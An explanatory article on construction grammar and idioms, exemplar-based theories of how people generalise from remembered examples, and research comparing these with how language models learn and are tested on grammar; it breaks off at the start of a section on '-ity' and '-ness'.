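# Construction grammar, learning from examples, and how language models handle idioms

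## Why idioms gave rise to construction grammar, and why the theory is applied to language models

Construction grammar is a family of linguistic theories which hold that knowing a language means knowing many constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a meaning or function. A construction can be as small as a word part, such as the *un-* of *unfair*, or as large as a pattern for whole sentences. The theory developed in the 1980s, largely from work on idioms, which are conventional expressions whose meaning or grammar a speaker could not work out from the rest of the language. Linguists now also apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these models also learn language from how people use it.

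Construction grammarians oppose the view that linguistic knowledge consists of a list of words and a set of general rules for combining them. *Regularity and Idiomaticity in Grammatical Constructions* (Fillmore, Kay and O'Connor, 1988) describes this as a division between what speakers know outright and what they can figure out. For example, an English speaker who has learned *red*, *ball* and how adjectives modify nouns can figure out *red ball* without having to learn the phrase.

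### Three expressions that strain the picture

*Kick the bucket* means "die". Its grammar is ordinary, a verb with its object, but no part of the meaning belongs to *kick* or to *bucket*. If the whole phrase is entered in the word list as one long word, it is an unusual word, because the past tense falls in the middle (*kicked the bucket*). The phrase also resists changes that most verb phrases accept. Corver, Van Craenenbroeck and colleagues (2019), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on verbal idioms, point out that *The bucket was kicked* can only be about a real bucket. *Bob kicked the painful bucket* and *He kicked the tub* also have only a literal meaning.

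*Spill the beans* is far more flexible. *The beans were spilled*, *Bob spilled the juiciest beans first* and even *spill the gossip* all keep the figurative sense. The usual explanation is that its meaning divides between its words, with *spill* meaning "divulge" and *the beans* meaning "the secret". Linguists call this decomposability, the degree to which parts of an idiom's meaning belong to its individual words. It is not a clean test, because the result can depend on the paraphrase. Corver and colleagues note that the meaning of *hit the road* has one part when paraphrased as "leave" but two when paraphrased as "start on a journey".

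A word list can accommodate both idioms only if each entry also records which grammatical operations the phrase allows. Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) conclude in *Dancing with Deer* that either the lexicon has to contain syntax, or the rules of syntax have to apply to some words and not others. Either way, it is hard to keep the lexicon and syntax strictly separate.

*Let alone* is even harder to explain. Speakers can make unlimited new sentences like *I doubt you could get Fred to eat shrimp, let alone Louise squid*, so listing them is pointless, and no general rule for joining phrases produces them. Fillmore and colleagues analyze *let alone* as a conjunction that contrasts one or more elements with their counterparts (Fred with Louise, shrimp with squid), usually in a negative or doubtful context. The two halves must also be points on a scale, ordered so that the first guarantees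 the second. A man who didn't make colonel certainly didn't make general, so *He didn't make colonel, let alone general* works, but the reverse order sounds wrong.

The idiom also has a role in conversation. Somebody has raised the question of whether he made general, and the speaker answers it while offering something more informative. A later paper, *An afterthought on let alone*, adds a second use, in which the first half is what matters to the conversation and the rest is an afterthought. A learner of English has to acquire the word order, the scale and the conversational use together.

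### The edge of the grammar

Generative grammar, which Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s, dominated North American linguistics for much of the later twentieth century. Its practitioners describe a language with explicit rules that generate its sentences, and they wanted general rules and a short list of memorised items. Idioms fitted this approach badly. According to Bonial and colleagues, the usual solution was to treat them as frozen chunks in the lexicon. *Constructionist Approaches* (Ungerer and Hartmann, 2023) recalls that Di Sciullo and Williams famously compared the lexicon in 1987 to a prison that "contains only the lawless".

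Around 1980, Chomsky separated a "core" of general principles from a "periphery" of exceptions peculiar to one language, and idioms were treated as part of the periphery. The distinction was never firm, and Joseph (1992), in *'Core' and 'Periphery' in Historical Perspective*, counts ten different characterisations of it in Chomsky's work of the period. Later versions of the theory gave it much less weight.

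Bruening (2019), in *Idioms, Collocations, and Structure*, points out that generative syntacticians have used idioms as evidence for decades, and argues that idioms obey the same structural constraints as wholly literal collocations (habitual combinations such as *brush one's teeth*). Corver and colleagues see a growing consensus that idioms have more regular grammar than linguists once assumed. They cite Christiane Fellbaum's study of English and German texts, which found that speakers rearrange verbal idioms of every type in everyday use. On this view, syntax builds *kick the bucket* exactly as it builds *kick the ball*, and only the idiom's meaning is stored separately.

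That reply works for *kick the bucket*. It works less well for *let alone*, where speakers also have to learn how the words are arranged, and Fillmore and colleagues based their case on patterns like this. They define as idiomatic anything that a language user "could fail to know while knowing everything else in the language". An appendix to the grammar that listed all such things would be very large, and many of its entries would be productive patterns. For example, *Him be a doctor?*, said in disbelief, follows the same pattern as *Your brother help me?* and any number of other sentences. A learner could not memorize these one at a time and would need a rule that pairs a form (a subject like *him*, a bare verb) with a use (challenging what someone has just said).

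So the appendix needs its own rules, which combine syntax, meaning and conditions of use. An ordinary rule such as "adjective plus noun" then looks like a simple case of the same kind of rule. It pairs a form with a way to compute its meaning, and it usually has no special conditions of use. A separate system for the core would therefore be redundant.

Fillmore and colleagues present this last step as a hope, and a reader can accept everything before it and still believe that general rules and special patterns differ in kind. Supporting the step requires evidence that the most ordinary patterns carry meanings too. The linguist Adele Goldberg offered some in a 1995 book, with sentences such as *Sally sneezed the napkin off the table*. *Sneeze* normally takes no object and doesn't describe moving something, so the sense that Sally caused the napkin to move seems to come from the sentence pattern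 itself.

### A classification of idioms

Fillmore and colleagues classify idioms in several ways, first by distinguishing decoding idioms from encoding idioms. A decoding idiom, such as *pull a fast one*, is one that a hearer could not confidently interpret without having learned it. An encoding idiom, such as *answer the door*, *wide awake* or *bright red*, is one that a speaker could not have predicted to be the conventional wording, even if a hearer would understand it at once. Every decoding idiom is also an encoding idiom, but not the reverse.

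Idioms also differ in their grammar. *Spill the beans* is a grammatical idiom, with its words in familiar positions, while *by and large* is extragrammatical, since you couldn't predict it from the rest of English. Substantive idioms have fixed words, and formal idioms are patterns that different words can fill. A substantive idiom can follow the pattern of a formal one. For example, the set saying *The bigger they come, the harder they fall* uses the same pattern as the freely invented *The more carefully you do your work, the easier it will get*. Some idioms have a pragmatic point, meaning a particular social or rhetorical purpose (*How do you do?*), and others, like *all of a sudden*, have none.

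Out of these distinctions comes a typology with three classes, according to whether the pieces and their arrangement occur elsewhere in the language.

| Class | With its words given | As an open pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar pieces, unfamiliarly arranged | *kith and kin* | *the X-er, the Y-er* |
| Familiar pieces, unfamiliarly arranged | *all of a sudden* | *second cousin three times removed* |
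| Familiar pieces, familiarly arranged | *tickle the ivories* | *Who's gonna make me?* (a question that conveys "nobody") |

No list could include every cousin term, such as *second cousin three times removed*, because the numbers can rise without limit. The general rules of English do not produce this pattern either, since there is no such phrase as *fourth chapter three ways rewritten*.

### Constructions, fixed parts and open slots

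Under Goldberg's 1995 definition, which Ungerer and Hartmann reproduce, a construction is any pairing of form and meaning with some feature that speakers could not strictly predict from its parts or from other constructions. In 2006 she widened the definition to include fully predictable patterns that occur often enough. *I love you* is fully predictable, yet speakers probably store it whole, and they say *innocent bystanders* where *uninvolved people* would be just as regular. The category has unclear boundaries because "often enough" has no set threshold and predictability comes in degrees. More recently, Goldberg's *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models* has described a construction as a cluster of imperfect memory traces that overlap in form, function and context, a description that already contains a theory of how people generalise from examples.

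All versions of the theory share the idea of a learned pairing of form and meaning, which can be any size. Most constructions combine fixed words with open slots that different words can fill. The proportion of fixed words to open slots varies continuously.

| Construction | Fixed part | Open slots |
|---|---|---|
| *It takes one to know one* | every word | none |
| *trip the light fantastic* | everything except the verb's ending | the form of *trip* |
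| *blow one's nose* | *blow* and *nose* | the verb's ending and the owner of the nose |
| *let alone* | those two words | the contrasting elements and the rest of the sentence |
| *the X-er, the Y-er* | *the*, twice, and the comparative forms | the words compared and the clauses after them |
| *She told the children the story* | no word, only the order | subject, verb and both objects |

Some phrases fall between fixed and open, with words that are likely but not required. Goldberg found *hazard a guess* only 187 times in a corpus of about a billion words of American English, but *a guess* follows 49% of the uses of *hazard* as a verb. When she asked 20 adults to continue the sentence *I can't try to hazard …*, about half of them supplied *a guess*.

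### What a language model learns to predict

Continuing a text is also the task on which developers train a language model. The model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the main phase of training, a procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in an enormous body of text. Developers don't write grammar rules or a list of idioms into the network. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) puts the pretraining of one recent model family, Qwen 3, at about 36 trillion tokens.

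Pretraining produces a base model. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the model replies by continuing it one token at a time.

Researchers usually express a model's probabilities as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability:

surprisal(wₜ) = −log₂ P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and the words after the bar are its context. A probability of 0.49 gives a surprisal of about 1 bit, and a probability of 0.01 gives 6.6 bits, so high surprisal means an unexpected word. The surprisal of a whole sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

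### Two ways of testing a model

The first method compares probabilities. A researcher writes a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, such as *Every child has studied* and *Every child have studied*, and counts the model as correct if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The best-known English collection, BLiMP, has 67,000 such pairs, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026).

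Why pairs? Probability is not grammaticality, and critics object that people can judge a sentence without seeing a rival to it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a small model of where sentences come from. Writing s for the sentence, m for a message the speaker might intend and g for whether the speaker expresses it grammatically, they have

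P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all m and g.

A sentence can therefore be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because hardly anyone would want to express its message. GPT-2, an early model, gives a higher surprisal to the grammatical *The moons emerge* than to the ungrammatical *The moon emerge*, presumably because people seldom write about several moons. No single probability threshold could therefore separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But if two sentences express nearly the same message, the message's probability, P(m), cancels out, and the remaining difference reflects the grammar. Three predictions from this framework held up on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Keeping the message the same is difficult with idioms, since changing one word of *kick the bucket* changes the message from dying to kicking something.

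The second method is to give the model both sentences in a prompt, ask which is better, and score the answer. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, show that the two methods can give different results. A researcher can measure directly whether *are* is more probable than *is* after the words *The keys to the cabinet*, or put the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. The two sets of probabilities would be identical if the model's answers reflected its predictions perfectly, but answering the question also requires the model to follow the instruction and to report on a sentence as well as continue it. In the six models they tested, from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, direct measurement generally did as well as asking or better. A wrong answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence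 that a model lacks the pattern. Song, Mahowald and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reached a compatible result with 21 open models, whose answers did not faithfully reflect their own probabilities.

When asked to choose between two sentences, models sometimes choose by position, regardless of what the sentences say. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 minimal pairs, presenting each pair twice with the order reversed. Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of pairs. The study also found that comparing probabilities can mislead. Standard Ukrainian requires a special form of a name for addressing someone, but the models gave the higher probability to the ordinary form in about six cases out of seven.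 A model with further training on Ukrainian text got 95% of these pairs right after a correction for length, so the other models' errors probably came from their training data.

The gap between the methods is also changing. Chen and Jumelet tested six model families on agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, in 101 languages. For the largest post-trained model in each family, accuracy averaged 78.3% by probability and 69.6% by asking the model, the usual pattern. Google's Gemma 4 reversed this, scoring 76.1% by probability and 82.3% by asking. Before post-training, it scored 85.6% and 84.4%, so the reversal comes mostly from a drop in the probability score.

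Researchers often have to rely on prompts because companies tend to restrict access to the probabilities of their proprietary models, which is one reason *Explain-then-Process* (2025) gives for prompting. Some questions are also hard to test with a minimal pair. A low surprisal for a well-formed *let alone* sentence is evidence about how the model handles the sentence's form, but it doesn't show whether the model can work out who is less likely to eat squid. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) takes up that question.

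### One theory for two kinds of learner

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* for using construction grammar in these tests. They describe rules as containing only variables and taking no account of context, frequency or similarity, whereas constructions mix fixed words with open slots and are sensitive to all three. Language models produce fluent text without hand-written rules, and where a model departs from a rule, it may be doing what people do. For example, people don't interpret *green tea* by looking for things that are both green and tea, and the drink is more yellow than green.

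This is a strong argument for changing the tests, but it does not establish that models learn as people do, since two learners could come to expect *a guess* after *hazard* in different ways. A model of the kind Bonial and colleagues discuss is trained only on text, whereas a person who hears that a remark was *below the belt* also remembers who was there and what was going on. It remains an open question whether one theory of learning fits both people and models, even if both learn from usage.

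## How people are said to generalise from remembered examples and frequency

Many construction grammarians hold a usage-based view of learning, in which people build a grammar from the sentences they hear and say, using general abilities such as memory and categorisation rather than an inborn universal grammar. The linguist Joan Bybee has developed one of the fullest versions of this view. In *From Usage to Grammar* (2006), she defines grammar as "the cognitive organization of one's experience with language".

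### From single sentences to open patterns

In Bybee's account, people who hear a phrase store a memory of it, called an exemplar, which includes its sound, meaning and situation. If the phrase matches an exemplar they already have, that exemplar gets stronger, and if it differs slightly, they store a new one close to the old one. Memories fade unless they are renewed. Because adults have far more memories than young children, one phrase hardly changes what an adult knows but can matter a good deal to a child.

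Bybee argues that people store the circumstances of a phrase even when they have heard it only once. Her argument uses a joke that Paul Kay and Charles Fillmore discuss. A diner asks, *Waiter, what's this fly doing in my soup?*, and the waiter replies that he believes it's the backstroke. The diner is complaining, but nothing in the words or grammar of the question expresses disapproval. English speakers must have learned this implication because they repeatedly heard questions of this form from people who disapproved of something. They could notice the repetition only if they remembered the disapproval from the first occasion. This is a good argument that people retain something about context, but it doesn't establish how detailed the memory is or how long it lasts.

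Similar exemplars then form clusters, and a cluster can become a construction. Bybee (2013), in *Usage-based Theory and Exemplar Representations of Constructions*, gives the example of the family that includes *drive someone crazy*, *drive someone mad* and *drive someone up the wall*. Each new instance strengthens what all the instances share, above all the verb *drive*. The words that differ between instances form a category, which is an open slot. The slot after *drive* can refer to almost any animate being, but nearly all the expressions in the last slot mean "crazy".

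The pattern becomes more abstract because repeated use reinforces the shared features and not the incidental ones. A hearer who has met *drive* with *me*, *him* and *the neighbours* has little reason to connect the construction with any one of them. But speakers still remember the details, and they sometimes extend a construction on the basis of one that no general definition would include. The Spanish verb *quedarse*, "to become" or "to end up", appeared in the thirteenth century with *solo* ("alone"). Later speakers used it with words for "orphaned" and "widowed", and with phrases such as *sin heredero* ("without an heir"). By the fifteenth century they were using it with *sin armas* ("without weapons") and *sin deuda* ("without debt"). Being without debt has nothing to do with being alone, and these later phrases share only the word *sin*. Bybee infers that speakers were copying particular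 phrases they remembered.

Children also seem to start with particular words. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose 2003 book *Constructing a Language* applies the usage-based view to children, kept a diary of his daughter's early speech. She used some verbs in only one frame, such as *cut* with the thing cut, but used *draw* in several. If she had a general rule for verbs and their objects, she should have been able to use *cut* in the same frames as *draw*. Tomasello concluded that young children have many small patterns, each tied to a word, and connect them later.

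### Token frequency and type frequency

Two kinds of frequency matter in this account. Token frequency is how often a particular expression occurs, and type frequency is how many different words or expressions occur in a pattern. Bybee illustrates the difference with the linguist Hans Boas's count of the *drive* construction with an adjective in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. Boas found 253 instances, which is the construction's token frequency in that corpus. They contained only eight different adjectives, so the adjective slot had a type frequency of eight. One of them, *wild*, had a token frequency of 22.

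High token frequency entrenches an expression, which means that repetition strengthens it in memory and makes it easier to retrieve whole. Entrenched expressions resist change. English speakers still say *kept*, but some now say *weeped* for *wept*, because *weep* is rare enough for the regular pattern to replace the irregular one. Very frequent expressions can even separate from the words they were once related to. *Went* was the past tense of *wend* until it became so common that it separated from *wend* and became the past tense of *go*. Similarly, *be going to* in Shakespeare usually still meant that somebody was travelling in order to do something. As it became more common, speakers shortened it to *gonna*, and it came to express intention and then the future. Nobody says *I'm gonna the shops*, because the short form belongs only to the newer construction.

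High type frequency, meaning that many different words fill a pattern's slot, makes the pattern productive, so speakers use it with new words. Bybee gives two reasons. Having more fillers gives a new word more models to resemble. Also, people retrieve very common expressions whole, but they use the general pattern to understand rare ones, and this strengthens the pattern. A thousand repetitions of *it drives me crazy* may therefore do less to make the construction productive than a few dozen different fillers would. Meaning also limits which fillers speakers will accept. They can readily say *drive me bananas* or *drive me bonkers*, but not *drive me to pneumonia*.

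Token frequency can help produce new expressions, as type frequency does, as well as preserve old ones, because new phrases can form by analogy with a frequently repeated one. Bybee and David Eddington found evidence of this in a study of *quedarse*. In a corpus of about two million words, *quedarse inmóvil* ("to become motionless") occurred 17 times, while fifteen expressions of similar meaning occurred one to three times each. Bybee and Eddington then asked 48 speakers in Spain to rate sentences from the corpus. The speakers rated the frequent phrases highest. They also rated rare phrases that resembled a frequent one well above rare phrases that did not (p < 0.0001), although both kinds were equally genuine Spanish.

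Bybee argues that a frequent phrase can serve as a centre unless it is so frequent that it has become independent of its construction. She acknowledges that nobody can yet put numbers on these levels of frequency. Until somebody does, the theory can fit almost any effect of frequency after the fact, which makes it hard to test on this point.

### A formula for similarity

Psychologists had already worked out a more exact version of the idea for categories in general. Their Generalised Context Model, mainly the work of Robert Nosofsky, starts from the assumption that people classify a new thing by comparing it with every example they remember. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

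s = exp(−c · d)

Here d is the distance between the new item and a stored exemplar, and c sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (Nosofsky, 1988) uses the simplest version, in which c is 1. Each exemplar is a point in a space whose dimensions are the properties people attend to. In one version of the model, the distance is the sum of the differences along those dimensions, so the effects on similarity multiply. If a difference in meaning and a difference in form each halve the similarity, an exemplar that differs in both ways has a quarter of the full similarity.

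The probability that a person puts new item i into category J is that category's share of all the similarity:

P(J | i) = (Σ Nⱼ · sᵢⱼ over the exemplars j in J) ÷ (Σ Nₖ · sᵢₖ over all exemplars k)

N is the weight of an exemplar. It is 1 for every exemplar if the calculation uses types, or the number of times the person has encountered that exemplar if it uses tokens.

The choice can reverse the prediction. Suppose a speaker has just learned *round the twist*, a British phrase for "crazy", and wants to complain about a noise. She could say that it *drives* her round the twist or that it *sends* her there. Both verbs occur in Bybee's family of expressions, though *drive* is far more common. The distances and counts below are invented, and c is 1.

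| Stored phrase | Distance from *round the twist* | Similarity | Times heard | Similarity × times heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *drive* someone *crazy* | 2 | 0.135 | 60 | 8.12 |
| *drive* someone *mad* | 2 | 0.135 | 30 | 4.06 |
| *drive* someone *up the wall* | 1 | 0.368 | 10 | 3.68 |
| *send* someone *round the bend* | 0.5 | 0.607 | 4 | 2.43 |
| *send* someone *over the edge* | 1 | 0.368 | 2 | 0.74 |

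If each phrase counts once, the similarities for *drive* add up to 0.64 and those for *send* to 0.97. The probability of *drive* is 0.64 ÷ 1.61, or about 40%, so she will probably say *sends*. If each phrase counts once for every time she has heard it, the totals are 15.86 and 3.16, and the probability of *drive* rises to 83%. *Crazy* and *mad* are not much like *round the twist*, but she has heard them so often that their frequency outweighs their low similarity.

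The result also depends on c. If c is 3, distant exemplars count for very little, and the token-weighted probability of *drive* drops to 42%. Using the formula to find out whether people count types or tokens therefore requires estimating c at the same time. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) asked 22 English speakers to choose between endings such as *-ity* and *-ness* for made-up adjectives. The version of the exemplar model that counted types matched the speakers' choices better than the version that counted tokens, and Hofmann and colleagues concluded that language models differ from people in this respect.

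An exemplar model can also produce behaviour that looks like knowledge of an abstract summary. In a 1977 experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, people learned to sort descriptions of individuals into two clubs. Each description gave an age, a level of education and a marital status, each with four possible values. Value 1 was typical of one club and value 2 of the other. During training, participants never saw the perfectly typical member with value 1 on all three properties, yet they later classified it more confidently than any description they had seen. But when they were asked whether they had seen a description before, that typical member averaged only 0.49 on a scale from −5 to +5, while a frequently shown description with two typical values and one atypical value averaged 3.27.

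Other psychologists took this as evidence that people store an abstract summary of each club alongside the examples. Nosofsky showed that the examples alone would be enough. His model classifies a description by how much of its similarity to the remembered examples comes from each club, and recognises it by its total similarity to all of them. The typical member resembles its own club far more than the other, so its own club's share is high, but it lacks the strong memory that a frequently shown description has. With one adjustable number, the model's predictions had rank correlations of 0.95 with the classification ratings and 0.94 with the recognition ratings. Nosofsky fitted averages across people and tested only the order of the ratings, and the model badly underestimated how well people would recognise one description. Even so, the result means that generalising well is not enough to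 show that people store an abstraction.

### Why people say *baked him a cake* but not *explain me this*

English speakers commonly describe giving with either the double object construction, where the recipient comes first (*give her the book*), or the *to*-dative, where the recipient follows *to* (*give the book to her*). Linguists call the choice between them the dative alternation. Some verbs are more strongly associated with one construction than the other. Ungerer and Hartmann cite corpus research by Stefan Gries and Anatol Stefanowitsch that linked *give*, *tell* and *show* to the double object construction, and *allocate* and *accord* to the *to*-dative.

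*Give* accounts for roughly half of all uses of the double object construction, according to Goldberg, who thinks the construction got its meaning of transfer from this one verb. Baking does not normally involve a recipient, but hearers of *She baked him a cake* understand that she meant to give it to him. Reinterpreting a word to fit its construction is called coercion, and it can happen with specific phrases too. Goldberg found an example in which a writer would "hesitate to hazard a particular percentage", where *hazard* alone suggests a guess because *a guess* so often follows it.

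If speakers can stretch constructions like this, it is not obvious why they don't say *Explain me this*. The meaning is clear, and *Tell me this* is acceptable. Parents seldom correct such sentences, and a child cannot reject every combination she has never heard, or she could never say anything new.

Goldberg and others answer with statistical preemption, which is learning to avoid a wording because another is regularly heard where it would have been expected. A child who knows *tell me the rules* may expect to hear *explain me the rules*, and instead she hears *explain the rules to me* or *explain to me the rules*. Goldberg describes learning from such mismatches as error-driven, because each wrong expectation adjusts what the learner will expect next time. The same process would get rid of *goed*. A child who has learned *walked* and *played* may expect *goed*, but whenever adults talk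 about going somewhere in the past, they say *went*. One can express the strength of preemption as a probability:

strength = P(the established wording | a situation where the new wording would also have fitted)

For *went* this is almost 1. For *explain*, the most informative sentences are ones like *explain to me why the train was late*. A speaker using *tell* would almost certainly have put the short recipient, *me*, directly after the verb (*tell me why the train was late*), so the *to* after *explain* is striking.

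Preemption differs from entrenchment in which experiences count. If entrenchment alone made people reject *explain me this*, every use of *explain* should strengthen that rejection, including *she explained the plan* and *he couldn't explain it*. Preemption depends only on sentences that express what *explain me this* would have expressed. This also explains why *sneeze* can be used in new ways, as in *She sneezed the napkin off the table*. People mostly hear the verb in sentences such as *He sneezed*, which convey a different message and so don't compete with the new use. Preemption and entrenchment are hard to separate in ordinary speech, since a verb that is frequent overall is usually also frequent in the competing construction. Jeremy Boyd and Goldberg tried to isolate preemption from other influences in an experiment with adjectives.

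Preemption fits the similarity formula if the two wordings are the categories, but only with the right weights. For a child who needs the past tense of *go*, *went* is at distance zero. If she counts types, *went* is one item against every regular verb she knows, and *goed* may well score higher. If she counts tokens, *went* has a much better chance, because it is one of the most common past tenses in English. A learner who counts types when extending a pattern and tokens when blocking an extension cannot be using one fixed set of weights. Bybee would say that very frequent forms like *went* have become separate units that speakers retrieve directly. That is reasonable, but it adds direct retrieval to a formula that only sums similarities.

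### Evidence that people remember word sequences

The usage-based view depends on people remembering even expressions they could put together from their parts. Britt Erman and Beatrice Warren estimated in 2000 that ready-made word combinations make up about 55% of spoken and written English. But a combination can be common in texts without being stored in memory, so psychologists have looked for effects of storage on how people process these combinations.

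Arnon and Snider (2010), in *More than words*, compared pairs of four-word phrases with perfectly regular meanings, such as *don't have to worry* and the less frequent *don't have to wait*. They controlled for the frequency of the words and shorter sequences inside each phrase. *Seeing a phrase "time and again" matters* (Siyanova-Chanturia, Conklin and van Heuven, 2011) describes the task: participants had to decide as quickly as possible whether each phrase was possible in English. They responded faster to the more frequent phrases. Hernández, Costa and Arnon, in a later paper also titled *More than words*, found the same effect in intermediate to advanced speakers who had learned English later in life.

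Arnon and Snider found the effect among rare and moderately common phrases as well as very common ones. The review *Models of Language and Multiword Expressions* reports that a continuous measure of frequency fitted their data significantly better than a division into frequent and infrequent. It also reports continuous effects of phrase frequency on how accurately people recall phrases and how quickly they start naming pictures. These results are what one would expect if each encounter slightly strengthens a memory, rather than if memory holds only a limited number of fixed expressions, each admitted once it passes some threshold.

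Children show a similar effect. In *Stored Word Sequences in Language Learning*, Bannard and Matthews (2008) had 21 three-year-olds and 17 two-year-olds repeat short sequences of words. Some sequences, such as *sit in your chair*, were frequent in a corpus of 1.72 million words that adults had spoken to children. Others, such as *sit in your truck*, were matched but infrequent. Both age groups were significantly more likely to repeat the frequent sequences correctly. The three-year-olds also said *sit in your* faster when the next word was *chair* than when it was *truck*.

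Children might instead find the first sequence easier because they know more about the event, since chairs are for sitting in and trucks usually aren't. The eye-tracking experiment by Siyanova-Chanturia and colleagues largely avoids this problem by comparing phrases such as *bride and groom* with the reversed *groom and bride*, which has the same words, the same grammar and essentially the same meaning. Frequency still affected reading, and native speakers were also sensitive to which order was conventional.

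These experiments show that people keep track of how often they meet particular word sequences, but not that they store each sequence as a separate unit. A reader who had learned only how strongly *bride and* predicts *groom* would also read the conventional order faster. None of the experiments ask people to produce something new, so they support the claim about memory more directly than the claim that people generalise from what they remember.

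### Are stored examples enough?

Ben Ambridge, a psychologist who studies how children learn language, argued in *Against stored abstractions* (2019) that people do not need to store general patterns as well as examples. He proposed that people produce and understand new forms by analogy with many stored exemplars at once, each weighted by its similarity to the new case. They make the analogy when they need it and keep no general rule or pattern afterwards. This is more radical than Bybee's position, in which clusters of exemplars develop into lasting constructions.

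Ambridge argued that no abstraction draws the right boundaries. Nobody has found a definition of *table* that includes pool tables and tables of data but excludes chairs. A rule for the English past tense has to permit both *netted* and *bet* while ruling out *setted*. He made similar arguments about word sequences, sentence patterns and the sounds of speech. He also pointed to evidence, like Arnon and Snider's, that people store examples. If people store the examples anyway, and the examples can do everything the abstraction was supposed to do, the abstraction is redundant. Nosofsky's reanalysis of the club experiment shows how stored examples could replace an abstraction in a simple case.

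The journal *First Language* published the article in 2020 with replies from other researchers. Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020) agreed that brains and machines can both store exemplars, but argued that forming categories and storing abstractions is fundamental to both. On this view, a learner can store both examples and abstractions, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. That seems right about the phrase-frequency experiments, which show that people remember specifics but give little evidence about what else they remember.

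Syntactic priming poses a more specific difficulty. People who have just heard or produced a sentence pattern are more likely to use it again, even with entirely different words. After reading *The girl handed the paintbrush to the man*, for example, someone is more likely to describe the next picture with a *to*-dative. Kathryn Bock and Helga Loebell found in 1990 that surface resemblance was not enough to cause this effect. *Susan brought a book to Stella* makes another *to*-dative more likely, but *Susan brought a book to study* does not, though the two sentences differ only in the last word. In *An exemplar model should be able to explain all syntactic priming phenomena*, Messenger, Hardy and Coumel (2020) argued that Ambridge could not explain such priming without some level of abstract sentence structure. They added that rarer structures cause stronger priming. They also noted that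 repeating a verb boosts priming only briefly, while priming of the structure lasts much longer. If both effects came from one store of examples, it is not clear why they would fade at different rates.

An exemplar theorist can reply that the two sentences are not very similar, because Stella is a recipient and *study* is not. But this comparison relies on the category of recipient, which is an abstraction. The invented distances in the *round the twist* example have the same weakness, because the formula turns distances into predictions but something else has to supply the distances. Bybee accepts that an exemplar model is only a theory of memory, and that researchers must discover by other means which levels of abstraction people use. James McClelland, who helped to develop neural network models of learning in the 1980s, agreed in his reply to Ambridge that exemplar models are useful for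 explaining people's sensitivity to individual items. But he objected that they are shallow, because the theorist has to decide in advance what elements each example consists of. Deep neural networks learn useful ways to represent their input, and McClelland thought this was why they had been more successful with language.

Abbot-Smith and Tomasello (2006) had already proposed a compromise in *Exemplar-learning and schematization in a usage-based account of syntactic acquisition*, arguing that children first learn and retain exemplars, and that lasting abstract patterns gradually emerge from them. The strength of each pattern depends on how many exemplars support it and how similar those exemplars are in meaning, sound and use. A child could then know the double object construction firmly with *give* but only weakly with *bake*, and there would be no exact moment when she acquired it.

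Ambridge (2020) revised his view in *Abstractions made of exemplars*, his response to the commentators. He agreed that the choice between exemplars and abstractions was something of a false dichotomy. He still held that people store all the examples they hear, within the limits of attention and forgetting, but he now thought that they represent those examples again at several levels of abstraction when they use language. At one level, *give her the book* might be near other phrases about books, and at another it might be near *send him a letter*, which shares none of its words but arranges its participants in the same way.

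Ambridge named neural networks such as BERT and ELMo as simulations of this process. These language models from 2018 turn each word into a series of numerical representations, each computed from the one before and sensitive to the surrounding words. They illustrate the levels of abstraction better than they illustrate the storage of examples. Training leaves no list of sentences inside the network, so researchers have to find out from a model's behaviour whether it retains examples in anything like Ambridge's sense.

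## Whether language models generalise from stored examples

A language model can draw on examples in its prompt and examples in its training text. It processes the prompt as it answers, but the training text affects it only through its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusted. The weights are the closer parallel to human memory, because people build up their knowledge of a language over years. To look for stored examples in the weights, some researchers compare a model's choices with those of simpler programs whose workings they know. Others remove examples from the training text, train a new model and test which abilities it lacks.

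### Examples in the prompt and in the weights

The two sources can lead to different kinds of generalisation. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used a puzzle like this one, in which a red circle and a red square are both *daxes*, a blue square is a *wug*, and the learner has to name a blue circle. A learner who looks for a rule will answer *wug*, because colour alone accounts for all three examples. A learner who compares the blue circle with the examples has no clear answer, because the circle has the shape of one *dax* and the colour of the *wug*.

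The researchers first trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on an artificial version of the puzzle. The networks always followed the rule when the examples were in the training data, but when the examples were in the prompt, they gave the two answers equally often, as a learner who compares examples would.

By contrast, a language model with 70 billion weights, already trained on web text, relied partly on the rule when the examples were in its prompt. A model with 7 billion weights did so less, and one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on similarity. Chan and colleagues suggested that language contains many rule-like patterns, from which large models learn to look for rules. They did not test how the large models generalise from their weights, because they would have had to control the training text and retrain the models.

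### Choosing between *-ity* and *-ness*

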